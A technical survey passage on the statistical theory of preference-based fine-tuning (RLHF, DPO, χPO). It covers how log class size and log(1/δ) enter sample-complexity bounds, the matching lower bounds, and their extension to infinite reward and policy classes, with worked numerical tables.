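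But the developer chooses the features. The optimal regularized policy has log-probability log π_ref(a|x) + r(x, a)/β, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A developer who knows the reward features can use them as policy features and add log π_ref as one more, so d_P = d_R + 1. DPO's disadvantage in these bounds comes from using a policy class larger than the one the rewards induce. Nika and colleagues expect the two dimensions to differ more in tasks with many steps, which fits the argument about next-token probabilities.

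They also find a case that favors DPO. If no weighted sum of the features gives the true reward, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO's additional error is β times the KL divergence of the best available policy from the optimal regularized one, and they conclude that a smaller β can control it. This works only if the divergence grows more slowly than 1/β. DPO's additional error equals the gap between the two policies in reward minus penalty. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the policy features cannot tell them apart. Every available policy then also gives each half the time, and the error approaches 1/2 as β goes to zero.

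### Two reward functions, infinitely many policies

A reward function determines a single policy only because the penalty breaks ties. Without it, a policy can divide its probability among equally good responses in any proportion, so one reward function can have infinitely many optimal policies. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, show how this affects maximum likelihood. Each of their examples is a prompt paired with one correct answer, as in supervised fine-tuning, rather than a comparison, and the learner only has to give some correct answer to each new prompt.

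Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and R contains two reward functions. Under r₀ only 0 is correct, and under r₀₁ both answers are. If r₀ is the true function, every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both functions. A policy that answers 0 on every prompt in the data and 1 on every other prompt is optimal under r₀₁. It gives the data probability 1, so it is a maximum likelihood policy among those optimal for at least one function in R. With a million equally likely prompts and 10,000 demonstrations, it is wrong at least 99% of the time.

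The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, so the likelihood gives no reason to choose it over the others. For any sample size and any accuracy above 0, there is a distribution over prompts for which a maximum likelihood policy has lower accuracy. The bound based on log|Π| gives no guarantee because Π is infinite, even though log|R| is only 0.7.

Allowing only one policy per reward function, the one that chooses uniformly among the correct answers, fixes the example but can fail when the demonstrator does not choose uniformly. In the example, the data then have probability only 2⁻ⁿ under r₀₁, and maximum likelihood picks r₀. For a case where it fails, take one prompt with 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under the true reward function, 10 are correct under a second function, and one is correct under both. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, that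 answer has probability 1/11 under the uniform policy for the true function and 1/10 under the uniform policy for the second. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the second policy at every sample size, and that policy is correct 10% of the time.

The method of Joshi and colleagues avoids committing to one reward function. It gives every member of R a weight of 1 and processes the demonstrations one at a time:

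1. For each prompt, it gives the answer for which the reward functions that accept it have the largest total weight.
2. It then looks at the demonstrated answer and sets the weight of every function that rejects that answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every function that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the method's own. All other weights stay the same.

The total weight never increases. The method picks the answer with the most weight, so the functions that accept it weigh at least as much as those that accept the demonstrated answer. This still holds after leaving out the functions that accept both, so the weight removed in step 2 is at least the weight added in step 3. The true reward function's weight never drops to zero and doubles every time the method makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|.

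For a million reward functions, this is at most 19 mistakes over any number of prompts, although the method is never told which of its answers were wrong. Without the doubling, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to |R|. In both examples above, the method answers correctly from the start, because every function in the class accepts the right answer.

To get a policy for new prompts, the learner runs through m demonstrations once and then, for each new prompt, uses the weights from a randomly chosen step. If all the demonstrations are correct and every prompt has a correct answer, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

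(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million reward functions and δ = 0.05, about 5,300 demonstrations keep the error below 5%, however many correct answers each prompt has. The method stores a weight for every reward function and searches over all answers, so it is not a practical way to train a language model.

Maximum likelihood avoids this problem when it learns from comparisons, because they also include the answers that lost. If raters compare 0 with 1 often enough, their labels favor 0 under r₀ and split about evenly under r₀₁, so the likelihood distinguishes the two reward functions. The learner also fits at most |R| label distributions, however many policies are optimal for each reward function.

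The advantage of assumptions about rewards carries over. Any finite policy class can be turned into a reward class that is no larger by replacing each policy with a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give. For correct demonstrations, a guarantee in terms of log|R| therefore implies one in terms of log|Π|, but the converse fails. A learner can do well without reproducing the demonstrator's behavior. For example, if every answer is correct, the learner needs no data to answer well, but no amount of data would let it predict how the demonstrator would choose on prompts missing from that data.

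### Paying for both classes

The formula for π_r gives the best policy for a fitted reward model, but developers rarely compute it exactly. They train a network on a sample of prompts, and this network has to work on new prompts too. Huang and colleagues analyze this procedure in an appendix. The learner fits a reward model from R to n comparisons, then picks a policy from Π that maximizes the fitted reward minus a χ² penalty, averaged over n_x prompts without labels. They assume that R contains the true reward function and that Π contains the optimal policy under the penalty. For a suitable β, the regret is at most a constant times

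R_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ) + R_max · √( log(|Π|/δ) / n_x ) + ε_opt,

where ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimization in the second stage. The comparisons pay for the reward class and the unlabeled prompts pay for the policy class.

The appendix also gives explicit constants. The table uses them with R_max = 1, C = 2, δ = 0.05 and exact optimization, and allows a regret of 0.05 from each stage.

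| Reward models | Policies | Comparisons | Unlabeled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 626 million | 33,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 626 million | 436,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 8.2 billion | 436,000 |

The same loose conversion from probabilities to rewards as in χPO's bound inflates the comparison counts, so the useful information is in the differences between rows. Enlarging the policy class from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰⁰ members adds about 400,000 unlabeled prompts and no comparisons. A method that fits policies directly to the labels would need about 13 times as many comparisons for the larger class. Prompts are usually much cheaper than human labels, so two-stage training is attractive when a small reward class is plausible and a small policy class is not.

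The prompt term contains only log|Π| because the prompts are new and the reward model is already fixed when the second stage begins. If the developer reuses the prompts from the comparisons, as Swamy and colleagues did, a union bound over all pairs of a policy and a reward model puts log|Π| + log|R| in the prompt term, and n replaces n_x.

The penalty also needs care because the learner now estimates it from a sample, which may miss a few prompts where a policy has an enormous ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). Huang and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η, and set η to β/(8R_max). Without this change, their bound contains the worst coverage of any policy in Π, although only in a term that shrinks as 1/(n_x√n). The extra stage removes V_max from the bound, because a developer can limit the range of an explicit reward model directly.

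A developer can avoid the dependence on |Π| by not training a policy. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy generates N responses to each prompt and the reward model selects one. For a given N, each reward model determines one policy, so at most |R| policies are possible and the procedure needs no unlabeled prompts. It takes more computation, however, because every answer requires generating N responses.

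## Whether the logarithms of class size and confidence are necessary

The guarantees so far give a number of comparisons that is enough, but fewer might also be enough, because log(|R|/δ) could be a by-product of the union bound. Showing that the logarithms are necessary requires a lower bound, which states that every learning method fails on some problem when given fewer than a certain number of comparisons.

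A result showing that log N is necessary can hold only for some classes with N members, because choosing well among a thousand nearly identical reward models takes hardly any data.

### Telling reward functions apart

Lower bounds use problems that produce nearly the same data but have different correct answers. Two such problems are enough to show the dependence on δ. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by 0.2, so the better one wins 55% of comparisons, and the learner must identify it. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, any rule for choosing between two distributions P and Q has an average error probability of at least ¼ · exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of P from Q. Divergences add across independent labels, and each label here contributes about 0.02. The learner therefore needs at least about 50 · log(1/(4δ)) labels to keep its failure probability to δ.

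| δ | Lower bound on labels | Labels that a majority vote needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 270 |
| 0.001 | 280 | 950 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 970 | 3,600 |

No rule beats the majority vote on this problem, so the last column is the number of comparisons needed. The lower bound is too small by a factor of three to four, but both columns grow in proportion to log(1/δ) once δ is small.

For class size, the standard tool is Fano's inequality. If the true reward function is drawn at random from N candidates and the labels carry I nats of information about it, then any method for identifying the function fails with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log N. Reliable identification therefore requires nearly log N nats, and a label that is almost a coin flip provides very little information.

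*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) constructs a class that suits this argument. Its data are demonstrations, each a prompt with one response, but the class works for comparisons too. Each prompt is a string of N plus and minus signs, all strings are equally likely, and there are two possible responses. Reward function j gives the higher reward to the first response if the j-th sign is a plus and to the second if it is a minus. Any two reward functions rank the responses differently on half of the prompts.

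A policy can earn a high reward without identifying the true function, so the argument needs one more step. If the preferred response is again better by 0.2, a policy with regret of at most 0.05 under function j must give j's preferred response at least three quarters of the time. Because the signs are independent, no policy can do this for more than four functions at once. A policy with regret this low therefore narrows the N candidates to at most four, and the list version of Fano's inequality gives log(N/4) in place of log N.

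Each comparison carries at most 0.005 units of information. With δ = 0.05, every method therefore needs at least 915 comparisons for 1,000 reward functions and at least 2,230 for a million. By the likelihood argument with its union bound, about 3,980 and 6,750 comparisons, respectively, are enough for maximum likelihood to find the true function. The union bound is within a factor of about four of the best possible result on this class. For a general target regret ε, a reward gap of 4ε means that each comparison carries about 2ε² units, so the number of comparisons required is of order log N/ε².

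### How a KL penalty changes the rate

The argument above concerns reward alone. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, study reward minus a KL penalty. They write the weight on the penalty as 1/η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty, and η is 1/β in the notation used so far. For ε below 1/256 and η above 4, they prove that every method needs, on some problem, at least a constant times

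min{ η · log N / ε, log N / ε² }

comparisons to come within ε of the best policy. Here N is the covering number of the reward class, which counts near-duplicates once.

Their problem has M equally likely prompts with two responses each, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. On every prompt one response has reward c and the other has reward 0. The class contains a reward function for every way of choosing the better responses, 2^M in all, so log N is proportional to M. (In the version of the proof for numerical ratings, the last line sets N equal to M, but the theorem's logarithm matches the count of 2^M.)

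The proof compares pairs of reward functions that differ on a single prompt, rather than using Fano's inequality. Only the comparisons on that prompt, about n/M of them, help distinguish the two functions, and each adds at most c² to the KL divergence. If n is well below M/c², the learner fails to favor the better response on a constant fraction of the prompts. On this class, log N measures the number of separate yes-or-no questions, each of which needs its own labels.

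The penalty enters when we ask what a mistake costs. A policy that gives the better response no more than half the time loses at least

β · log cosh( c/(2β) )

on that prompt. This is about c²/(8β) when c is much smaller than β, and about c/2 when c is much larger. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the best policy itself gives the better response only 52.5% of the time. Splitting evenly costs 0.000125, compared with 0.005 if there were no penalty.

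Mistakes with a total loss of ε therefore correspond to a c² of order βε under a strong penalty and of order ε² under a weak one. Substituting these into M/c² gives the two terms of the minimum. The penalty reduces the loss from ignoring small reward differences, which turns 1/ε² into 1/ε. It doesn't reduce the number of questions or add information to the labels, so log N remains in the bound.

The faster rate applies only when the target error is below about β. A developer who cares only about reward gains nothing in general, because β must shrink with ε to keep the penalty's bias below ε, which makes log N/(βε) of order log N/ε² again. The theorem also doesn't include δ, because its proof shows failure only with constant probability.

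### Matching upper bounds and greedy sampling

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches this rate. Their central lemma bounds the loss in the objective, reward minus penalty, by 1/β times the squared error of the fitted rewards, averaged over the responses of a policy between the learned and the optimal one. Small errors enter only as squares because the objective is flat at its maximum. With maximum likelihood, the squared error falls as log(|R|/δ)/n, and so does the loss.

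The remaining difficulty is that the average runs over a policy that did not produce the data. The algorithm deals with this in two stages. It collects m comparisons from the reference policy, trains an intermediate policy on them, collects n more comparisons from that policy, and refits to everything. With rewards between 0 and B, it is enough to take m and n of order

m: exp(B) · D² · log(N/δ) / β²  and  n: exp(B) · log(N/δ) / (βε).

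D² compares the squared error on any single response with the average squared error on the reference policy's responses, after subtracting a constant for each prompt. It affects only the first stage, whose size depends on ε at most through log N. Once ε is below about β/D², the second stage dominates, and the upper bound has the same form as the lower one except for exp(B), the δ term and a finer scale for the covering number. In a synthetic test with five responses per prompt, the two-stage method had a much smaller loss than sampling only from the reference policy with the same number of comparisons.

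Many lower bounds are too coarse to establish whether the logarithms are necessary. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a lower bound for learners that must limit the influence of any single record, but it matches the paper's upper bound only up to logarithmic factors.

Later work simplified the algorithm to greedy sampling, in which the learner treats its fitted reward function as correct. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows why this works when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's, so the learner never stops trying a response that the reference policy gives.

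That factor is also the weakness of the result. For a fixed dataset, the theorem requires

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(|R|/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C is 1 if the comparisons come from the reference policy. With 1,000 reward functions and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 24,000 at β = 1 and 16 trillion at β = 0.1.

If the learner collects comparisons during training, its total loss over T rounds with a penalty is at most of order exp(1/β) · d · log(|R|T/δ), whereas without a penalty it can grow as √T. The eluder dimension d measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. It can be as large as |R| when each reward function singles out a different response, so the log |R| factor in the bound does not guarantee that the total loss grows only logarithmically in |R|.

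*Greedy Sampling* credits two other 2025 papers by Zhao and co-authors with reaching these rates first. One used optimism to obtain logarithmic total loss when the learner observes rewards directly, and the other used pessimism to obtain the 1/ε rate for fixed datasets. In synthetic experiments with six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling ended with slightly more total loss than the optimistic methods.

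The greedy results extend to preferences that form cycles. The data must then also cover a policy's opponents, and the penalty ensures this by keeping every opponent that matters within a bounded factor of the reference policy. However, the constant is much larger, about 800 times that of the Bradley-Terry result at β = 1.

### Rare prompts and unlucky samples

Chakraborty and Ma show that both logarithms can be necessary for a single class. In the simplest case, the learner gives one answer to each prompt and every demonstration is correct.

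The first construction spreads the difficulty over many prompts. It has one common prompt with a known answer and d rare prompts with two possible answers each. The class contains a reward function for every combination of answers, so d is about log₂ N. With m demonstrations, where m is at least d, each rare prompt has probability 1/(2m). It is missing from the data with probability at least one half, in which case the learner can only guess its answer. The expected error is therefore at least d/(8m), and the actual error exceeds half of that with probability at least 1/7. Reducing the error to ε thus takes on the order of (log N)/ε demonstrations.

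The second construction puts the difficulty into one prompt, which has probability 4ε and an unknown answer. All m demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − 4ε)^m. The learner must then guess, so for at least one of the two possible answers it fails with probability at least ½ · (1 − 4ε)^m. This bound does not depend on the size of the class. At ε = 0.05, the learner needs at least 11 demonstrations for δ = 0.05, 28 for δ = 0.001 and 90 for δ = 10⁻⁹.

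Since one class contains both difficulties, a learner needs enough data for the harder of the two. That amount is at least half the sum of what each requires, and log N + log(1/δ) equals log(N/δ), the expression that the union bound produces. The lower bound also holds for comparisons. A correct demonstration reveals everything about a prompt that comparisons on it could, so a learner with demonstrations could simulate the comparisons.

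### Returning several responses

Chakraborty and Ma mainly study a learner who may return k responses to each prompt and receives the reward of the best one. The demonstrator no longer has to be right, and the learner only has to match the demonstrator's average reward. The table gives the order of the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case.

| Responses returned | One fixed, unknown reward function | All N reward functions at once |
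|---|---|---|
| 1 | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| k ≥ 2 | (log N / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε |

Allowing two responses instead of one removes a factor of 1/ε. Suppose a demonstrator gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε and the wrong one otherwise. A learner with one response has to detect this slight bias, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. A learner with two responses can return both answers, so it does not have to determine which is right.

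Letting the learner give more responses to each prompt reduces only the class-size term. With k responses, an unseen prompt must have 2k possible answers for the learner to fail half the time, so N reward functions cover only about log N/log(2k) such prompts. The matching algorithm keeps a weight for each reward function, as the method of Joshi and colleagues does. For yes-or-no rewards, it multiplies a function's weight by 1 + k/4 whenever the function accepts the demonstrated answer but none of the learner's responses. A larger k therefore makes the right function stand out after fewer mistakes.

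For a million reward functions and ε = δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 1,396 demonstrations with k = 2 responses, 560 with k = 10 and 380 with k = 100. It never falls below 200, because more responses do not help against an unlucky sample. The analysis assumes that someone can pick the best of the k responses without error.

In the last column of the table, one policy must match the demonstrator under every reward function at once. The proof allows each function a failure probability of δ/N and applies the union bound, which reintroduces a full log N that k does not reduce. Chakraborty and Ma prove that this log N is unavoidable when ε is small compared with 1/k and the demonstrator may be imperfect.

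### Problems with a clear best response

These lower bounds describe the hardest problem for a given accuracy. A particular problem can be far easier. Chen and Tan (2024) show this for a fixed dataset in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, Bradley-Terry labels, bounded rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and a single best response to each prompt. The compared pairs must also determine all reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

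Their algorithm, RL-LOW, converts the share of wins in each compared pair into log-odds, which estimate a reward difference. To compare two responses to a prompt, it combines these estimates with the weights that minimize a bound on the variance, and it then picks the response that comes out ahead of all others. For large n, its expected regret is at most

exp( −n / (C · H) ),

where C depends only on the bound on the rewards. The hardness H is the largest value, over all responses that are not the best, of a variance factor divided by the squared reward gap. Halving the smallest gap can therefore quadruple H. A lower bound shows that no method can improve the dependence on H in general.

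Regret can decay exponentially on each fixed problem while the worst case over problems decays only as 1/√n, because the worst problem changes with n. The next table uses the earlier example of one prompt with two responses and a majority vote among n labels. Expected regret is the reward gap times the probability that the vote picks the worse response.

| Reward gap | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
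|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.0002 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| Worst gap for each n | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.0034 |

For a fixed gap, the regret eventually falls exponentially as n grows. But the worst gap depends on n. It is about 1.5/√n, and the regret there is about 0.34/√n. Worst-case lower bounds concern the regret at this worst gap, shown in the bottom row.

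With a fixed gap, reaching a small δ takes far fewer samples. Setting exp(−n/(CH)) equal to δ gives n = C · H · log(1/δ). The logarithm remains, as it must by the two-point argument, but it multiplies H instead of 1/ε². The bound no longer depends on the target error, because a learner who picks the best response to every prompt has no regret.

Class size still matters, but mainly because it affects when the exponential decay begins. In the class of sign strings with a reward gap of 0.2, maximum likelihood picks a wrong function after n comparisons with probability at most |R| · exp(−n/400). For 1,000 functions, this bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until n reaches about 2,800. After that, it halves with every 280 further comparisons.

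A method that takes δ as an input cannot easily exploit a gap. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues has regret of order √(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Bounding its expected regret requires adding a term of order δ for the samples on which the guarantee fails, and the best choice of δ then gives √(log n/n). Chen and Tan point out that an exponential rate would require a δ of about exp(−n/H), which the developer cannot set because H depends on the unknown rewards. RL-LOW does not take δ as an input, and its worst-case rate is 1/√n, without the extra logarithm.

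A developer who can choose which pairs to label can also use the reward gaps to reduce the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, assume that no pair is an exact tie and aim to rank every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. Earlier methods often choose the pairs with the widest confidence intervals for the reward difference. But an interval settles a pair's ranking only if it excludes zero, whatever its width. The ideal allocation of labels therefore minimizes the largest ratio of interval width to reward gap. A number of labels proportional to the square of that ratio times log(t/δ) suffices, where t is the number of labels collected, so the bound still depends on log(1/δ) even under the ideal allocation.

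## Infinite classes: what replaces the number of members

A reward class is infinite if even one weight can take any real value. Then log|R| is also infinite, and a bound of order √(log(|R|/δ)/n) is vacuous for every n. The union bound becomes infinite because it adds the same positive failure probability infinitely many times.

Statisticians nevertheless have good bounds for models with real-valued weights. Most of these bounds use the fact that members with nearly equal weights usually behave nearly alike, so a finite number of representatives can stand in for the whole class. (A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so the classes that developers use are literally finite, but analysts usually treat the weights as real numbers.)

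### A grid over the weights

A linear reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of d known features. If each weight lies between −5 and 5, and the absolute values of a response's features sum to at most 1, then rewards also lie between −5 and 5.

The count of ranking mistakes does not suit a grid, because a tiny change in one weight can reverse the order of two nearly tied responses. The Brier score, which is the square of the model's probability that the losing response would win, changes more smoothly. Changing a reward difference by s changes the score by at most 0.3s. The score also lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

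The argument has three steps:

1. Divide the range of each weight into intervals of width s and keep the midpoints. This gives a grid of N = (10/s)^d weight vectors.
2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the grid. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score of every grid point in the data is within t = √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)) of its expected score.
3. Take any other weight vector and round each weight to the nearest midpoint. Each weight moves by at most s/2, so a reward difference moves by at most s and the Brier score by at most 0.3s. This holds for the average score and for the expected score, so the two are within t + 0.6s of each other.

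The learner who minimizes the average score is therefore at most 2t + 1.2s worse than the best member of the class. The grid is used only in the proof, so the learner can choose weights that are not on it.

A coarse grid has a large rounding error and a fine one has many points. For ε = δ = 0.05, the argument gives these numbers:

| Spacing s | Grid points at d = 10 | Comparisons at d = 10 | Comparisons at d = 1,000 |
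|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10²⁴ | 29 million | 2.8 billion |
| 0.01 | 10³⁰ | 101,000 | 9.6 million |
| 0.002 | 10³⁷ | 78,000 | 7.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 10⁵⁰ | 96,000 | 9.3 million |
| 0.000001 | 10⁷⁰ | 132,000 | 12.9 million |

The choice of spacing matters little as long as the grid is not too coarse. If n is given instead of ε, s = 1/n is a convenient choice. The rounding error is then at most 1.2/n, and the log cardinality of the grid is d log(10n), which is of order d log n. With 10,000 comparisons, the resulting error bound is 0.15 for d = 10, but for d = 1,000 it is above 1 and therefore vacuous.

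A grid can also overstate how many comparisons are needed. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best member of a class can match n coin flips on average, without counting members. Suppose we limit the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to 5 and the length of each feature vector to 1. The Rademacher complexity of the reward differences is then at most 10/√n for every d, and about 30,000 comparisons suffice whether d is 10 or 1,000. This restricts the weights much more than before, since a thousand weights of 5 form a vector of length 158. For Bradley-Terry reward models with bounded rewards, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also bounds the largest gap between training loss and true loss over all parameter settings.

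### Brackets for likelihoods

Maximum likelihood uses the log loss, for which closeness in probability is not enough. Suppose a candidate assigns an observed label a probability of 0.001, and its representative on the grid assigns it 0.000001. The probabilities differ by less than 0.001, but the representative's log-likelihood is lower by 6.9. The representative may therefore have a lower likelihood than the truth even when the candidate has a higher one, so an upper bound on the representative's likelihood does not bound the candidate's.

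For an infinite class, the bracketing number can replace the number of members. A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, and it contains every candidate whose probabilities lie between the two for all labels and inputs. Its width is the gap between the two functions, summed over the labels. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of brackets of width at most ε that together contain the whole class. The upper function is at least as large as the probabilities of every candidate in its bracket, so its likelihood is at least as high as theirs. We therefore only need to bound the likelihoods of the upper functions.

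An upper function's values for the two labels can add up to more than 1, so it may not be a probability distribution. Zhan and colleagues use brackets of width 1/n, so the sum is at most 1 + 1/n. Over n comparisons, the expected likelihood ratio of the upper function to the truth is at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. Markov's inequality and a union bound over the N brackets then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no reward function in the class has a log-likelihood more than 1 + log(N/δ) above that of the truth. This is why their pessimistic method does not discard the true reward function.

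The bound on the Hellinger distance for finite classes carries over too, though the square root in its proof calls for narrower brackets. With brackets of width 1/n², replacing a candidate by its upper function raises the expected square root of the likelihood ratio by at most 1/n per comparison. Over n comparisons this costs at most another factor of e, and the result is

D²(p̂) ≤ 2 (log(N/δ) + 1) / n.

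For linear rewards, let B be the largest allowed length of the weight vector and M the largest length of a feature vector. Zhan and colleagues prove that log N(ε) is at most of order d log(BM/ε). They cover the weight vectors finely enough that every win probability is within ε/4 of one produced by a representative. They then subtract ε/4 from both of the representative's label probabilities to get the lower function and add ε/4 to get the upper one. Because a comparison has only two labels, the resulting bracketing number is about as large as the covering number.

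In the grid example, N(ε) is at most (10/ε)^d. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities is at most 7.2 percentage points. Getting the same guarantee with d = 1,000 requires about 13.7 million comparisons.

Zhan and colleagues also compare their regret bound with Zhu and colleagues' earlier bound for linear rewards. The two sample complexities depend on d and the target error in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. The sigmoid contributes a factor of exp(2r_max) to Zhan and colleagues' bound and exp(4BM) to Zhu and colleagues', where r_max is the largest reward and never exceeds BM. The general argument is therefore no worse in this respect than the one designed for linear rewards.

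### Infinitely many rules with few distinct predictions

A grid needs rewards that change smoothly with the weights. Combinatorial measures count distinct predictions instead, so they also work for ranking mistakes.

Suppose each response has a formality score between 0 and 1, and its reward is minus the distance between this score and an ideal level c. The class has one member for every c between 0 and 1. Given two responses, a member gives the more formal one a higher reward exactly when c lies above the midpoint of their scores. The midpoints of n comparisons divide the range of c into at most n + 1 intervals, and all values of c in the same interval rank every pair in the data the same way. On 1,000 comparisons, this infinite class therefore produces at most 1,001 different sets of predictions.

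The union bound does not apply to these patterns directly, because the data determine where the intervals lie. The standard proof therefore introduces a second sample of n comparisons. If a reward model's error on the first sample is far from its true error, it is probably also far from its error on the second. With all 2n comparisons held fixed, each one in the first sample is paired with one in the second, and a coin flip determines whether the two trade places. The class has at most 2n + 1 patterns on the 2n comparisons, and these do not depend on the coin flips. The union bound therefore applies to them, with Hoeffding's inequality for the coin flips, and log(2n + 1) replaces log|R|.

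The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v generalizes this. A class with VC dimension v can label n points in at most (en/v)^v ways when n is at least v, so v log(en/v) replaces the log cardinality. The formality class has v equal to 1. For linear reward models, v is at most d even with no limit on the weights, because doubling every weight changes no ranking.

The class of all functions from responses to scores is at the other extreme. If no response appears twice in the data, the class can produce all 2ⁿ patterns. The logarithm is n log 2, so dividing by n gives about 0.69 however large n is. More data do not help because the members that fit the labels perfectly disagree about every pair of new responses. If a coin flip determines the better response in each pair and there are far more pairs than comparisons, every learner is wrong on about half the new pairs.

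A class with a single weight can fall into either of these two cases. Let u be a score for each response and let the reward be sin(c·u), where c can be any real number. This class has one weight, like the formality class, but its VC dimension is infinite. If responses with scores 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on are each compared with a response whose score is 0, then for every pattern of wins and losses, some value of c produces it. The patterns require enormous values of c, at which the reward oscillates rapidly. If c is limited to the range from 0 to 1,000 and u also has a limited range, a finite grid works.

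### Choosing among several models

The VC dimension covers predictions with two possible values, but a policy may choose among many options. The Natarajan dimension d_N(Π) extends it to this case. It is the largest number m of prompts that can each be assigned a pair of different options so that, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to pick one option from each pair, some policy in Π makes exactly those picks. Each way requires a different policy, so d_N(Π) is at most log₂|Π| for a finite class.

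*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) uses this dimension to study how a developer can send each prompt to the best of K language models. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, the developer chooses two models to answer it, and a rater picks the better answer. The developer then selects a routing policy from Π. Every method has expected regret of order at least √(d_N(Π)/T) on some problem, and the paper's method reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

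The lower bound works like the one by Zhao and colleagues for KL-regularized learning, but uses d_N prompts on which the policies can make all the required picks. At each prompt, one model is better than the others by Δ = √(d_N/T), which is too small a gap to detect reliably with an average of T/d_N comparisons per prompt. The learner therefore picks the wrong model on a constant fraction of the prompts and loses Δ on each of them.

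The method compares pairs of models more often when their results are hard to predict. If it estimates that one pair splits evenly and another splits 90 to 10, it compares the first pair about 2.8 times as often. In simulations with three or five models and 1,000 rounds, the method usually led to lower regret than choosing pairs uniformly.

The upper bound requires all win probabilities to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and the estimates of them to converge faster than T^(−1/4). It also requires the policy class to have a limited covering number, where two policies count as close if they agree on most prompts. Classes with a finite VC dimension satisfy this last condition.

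The two bounds have the same rate but very different constants. For five models with win probabilities between 10% and 90%, the constant in the lower bound is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, and one of the constants in the upper bound is about 4 × 10⁷. The upper bound drops below 1 only after roughly 10²⁰ rounds. Both bounds are on expected regret, so neither includes a failure probability. Roy and colleagues also allow labels that violate the Bradley-Terry model, but they then measure regret by the scores of the closest Bradley-Terry model, which can rank the options differently from the raters.

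### How trivial the extension is

Huang and colleagues state their theorem for χPO with a finite policy class and call the extension to infinite classes "trivial via standard uniform convergence arguments". There is a good case for this, because the size of the class enters their proof only through the likelihood bound, where a bracketing number can replace |Π|. Truncation also bounds the log loss by keeping every predicted win probability away from 0 and 1. At R_max = 1, the predictions lie between 12% and 88%, and the loss never exceeds 2.13.

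Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* that covering numbers can replace the union bounds in their finite-class theorems, "changing only logarithmic factors". For a linear class, however, log|R| becomes d log n, which is large when d is 1,000.

The extension also restricts the class, because the theorem for χPO assumes that no policy implies a reward difference above V_max. A finite V_max always exists when there are finitely many prompts, responses and policies and no probability is zero, but it may not exist for an infinite class. For example, if a policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of features and the weights are unbounded, the implied reward differences are unbounded too. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can measure V_max and control it, for instance by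 clipping.

Smoothness requires more care for policies than for reward models, because a policy's implied reward depends on the ratio of its probability to the reference probability. A negligible change in the probability can change this ratio substantially. The table gives two examples at β = 0.1, before truncation.

| Reference probability | Policy's probability before | Policy's probability after | Change in DPO's implied reward | Change in χPO's implied reward |
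|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | −0.92 | −1.02 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | +0.24 | +100 |

In the first row the probability falls by less than 0.0001. If DPO previously gave the response a 50% chance of beating another one, it now gives it only 28%. If the new probability were zero, the implied reward would be minus infinity. In the second row a change of 0.001 moves χPO's implied reward by 100, because χPO adds the ratio itself to its logarithm. A set of policies that approximates every member of Π in probability may therefore approximate the implied rewards very badly.

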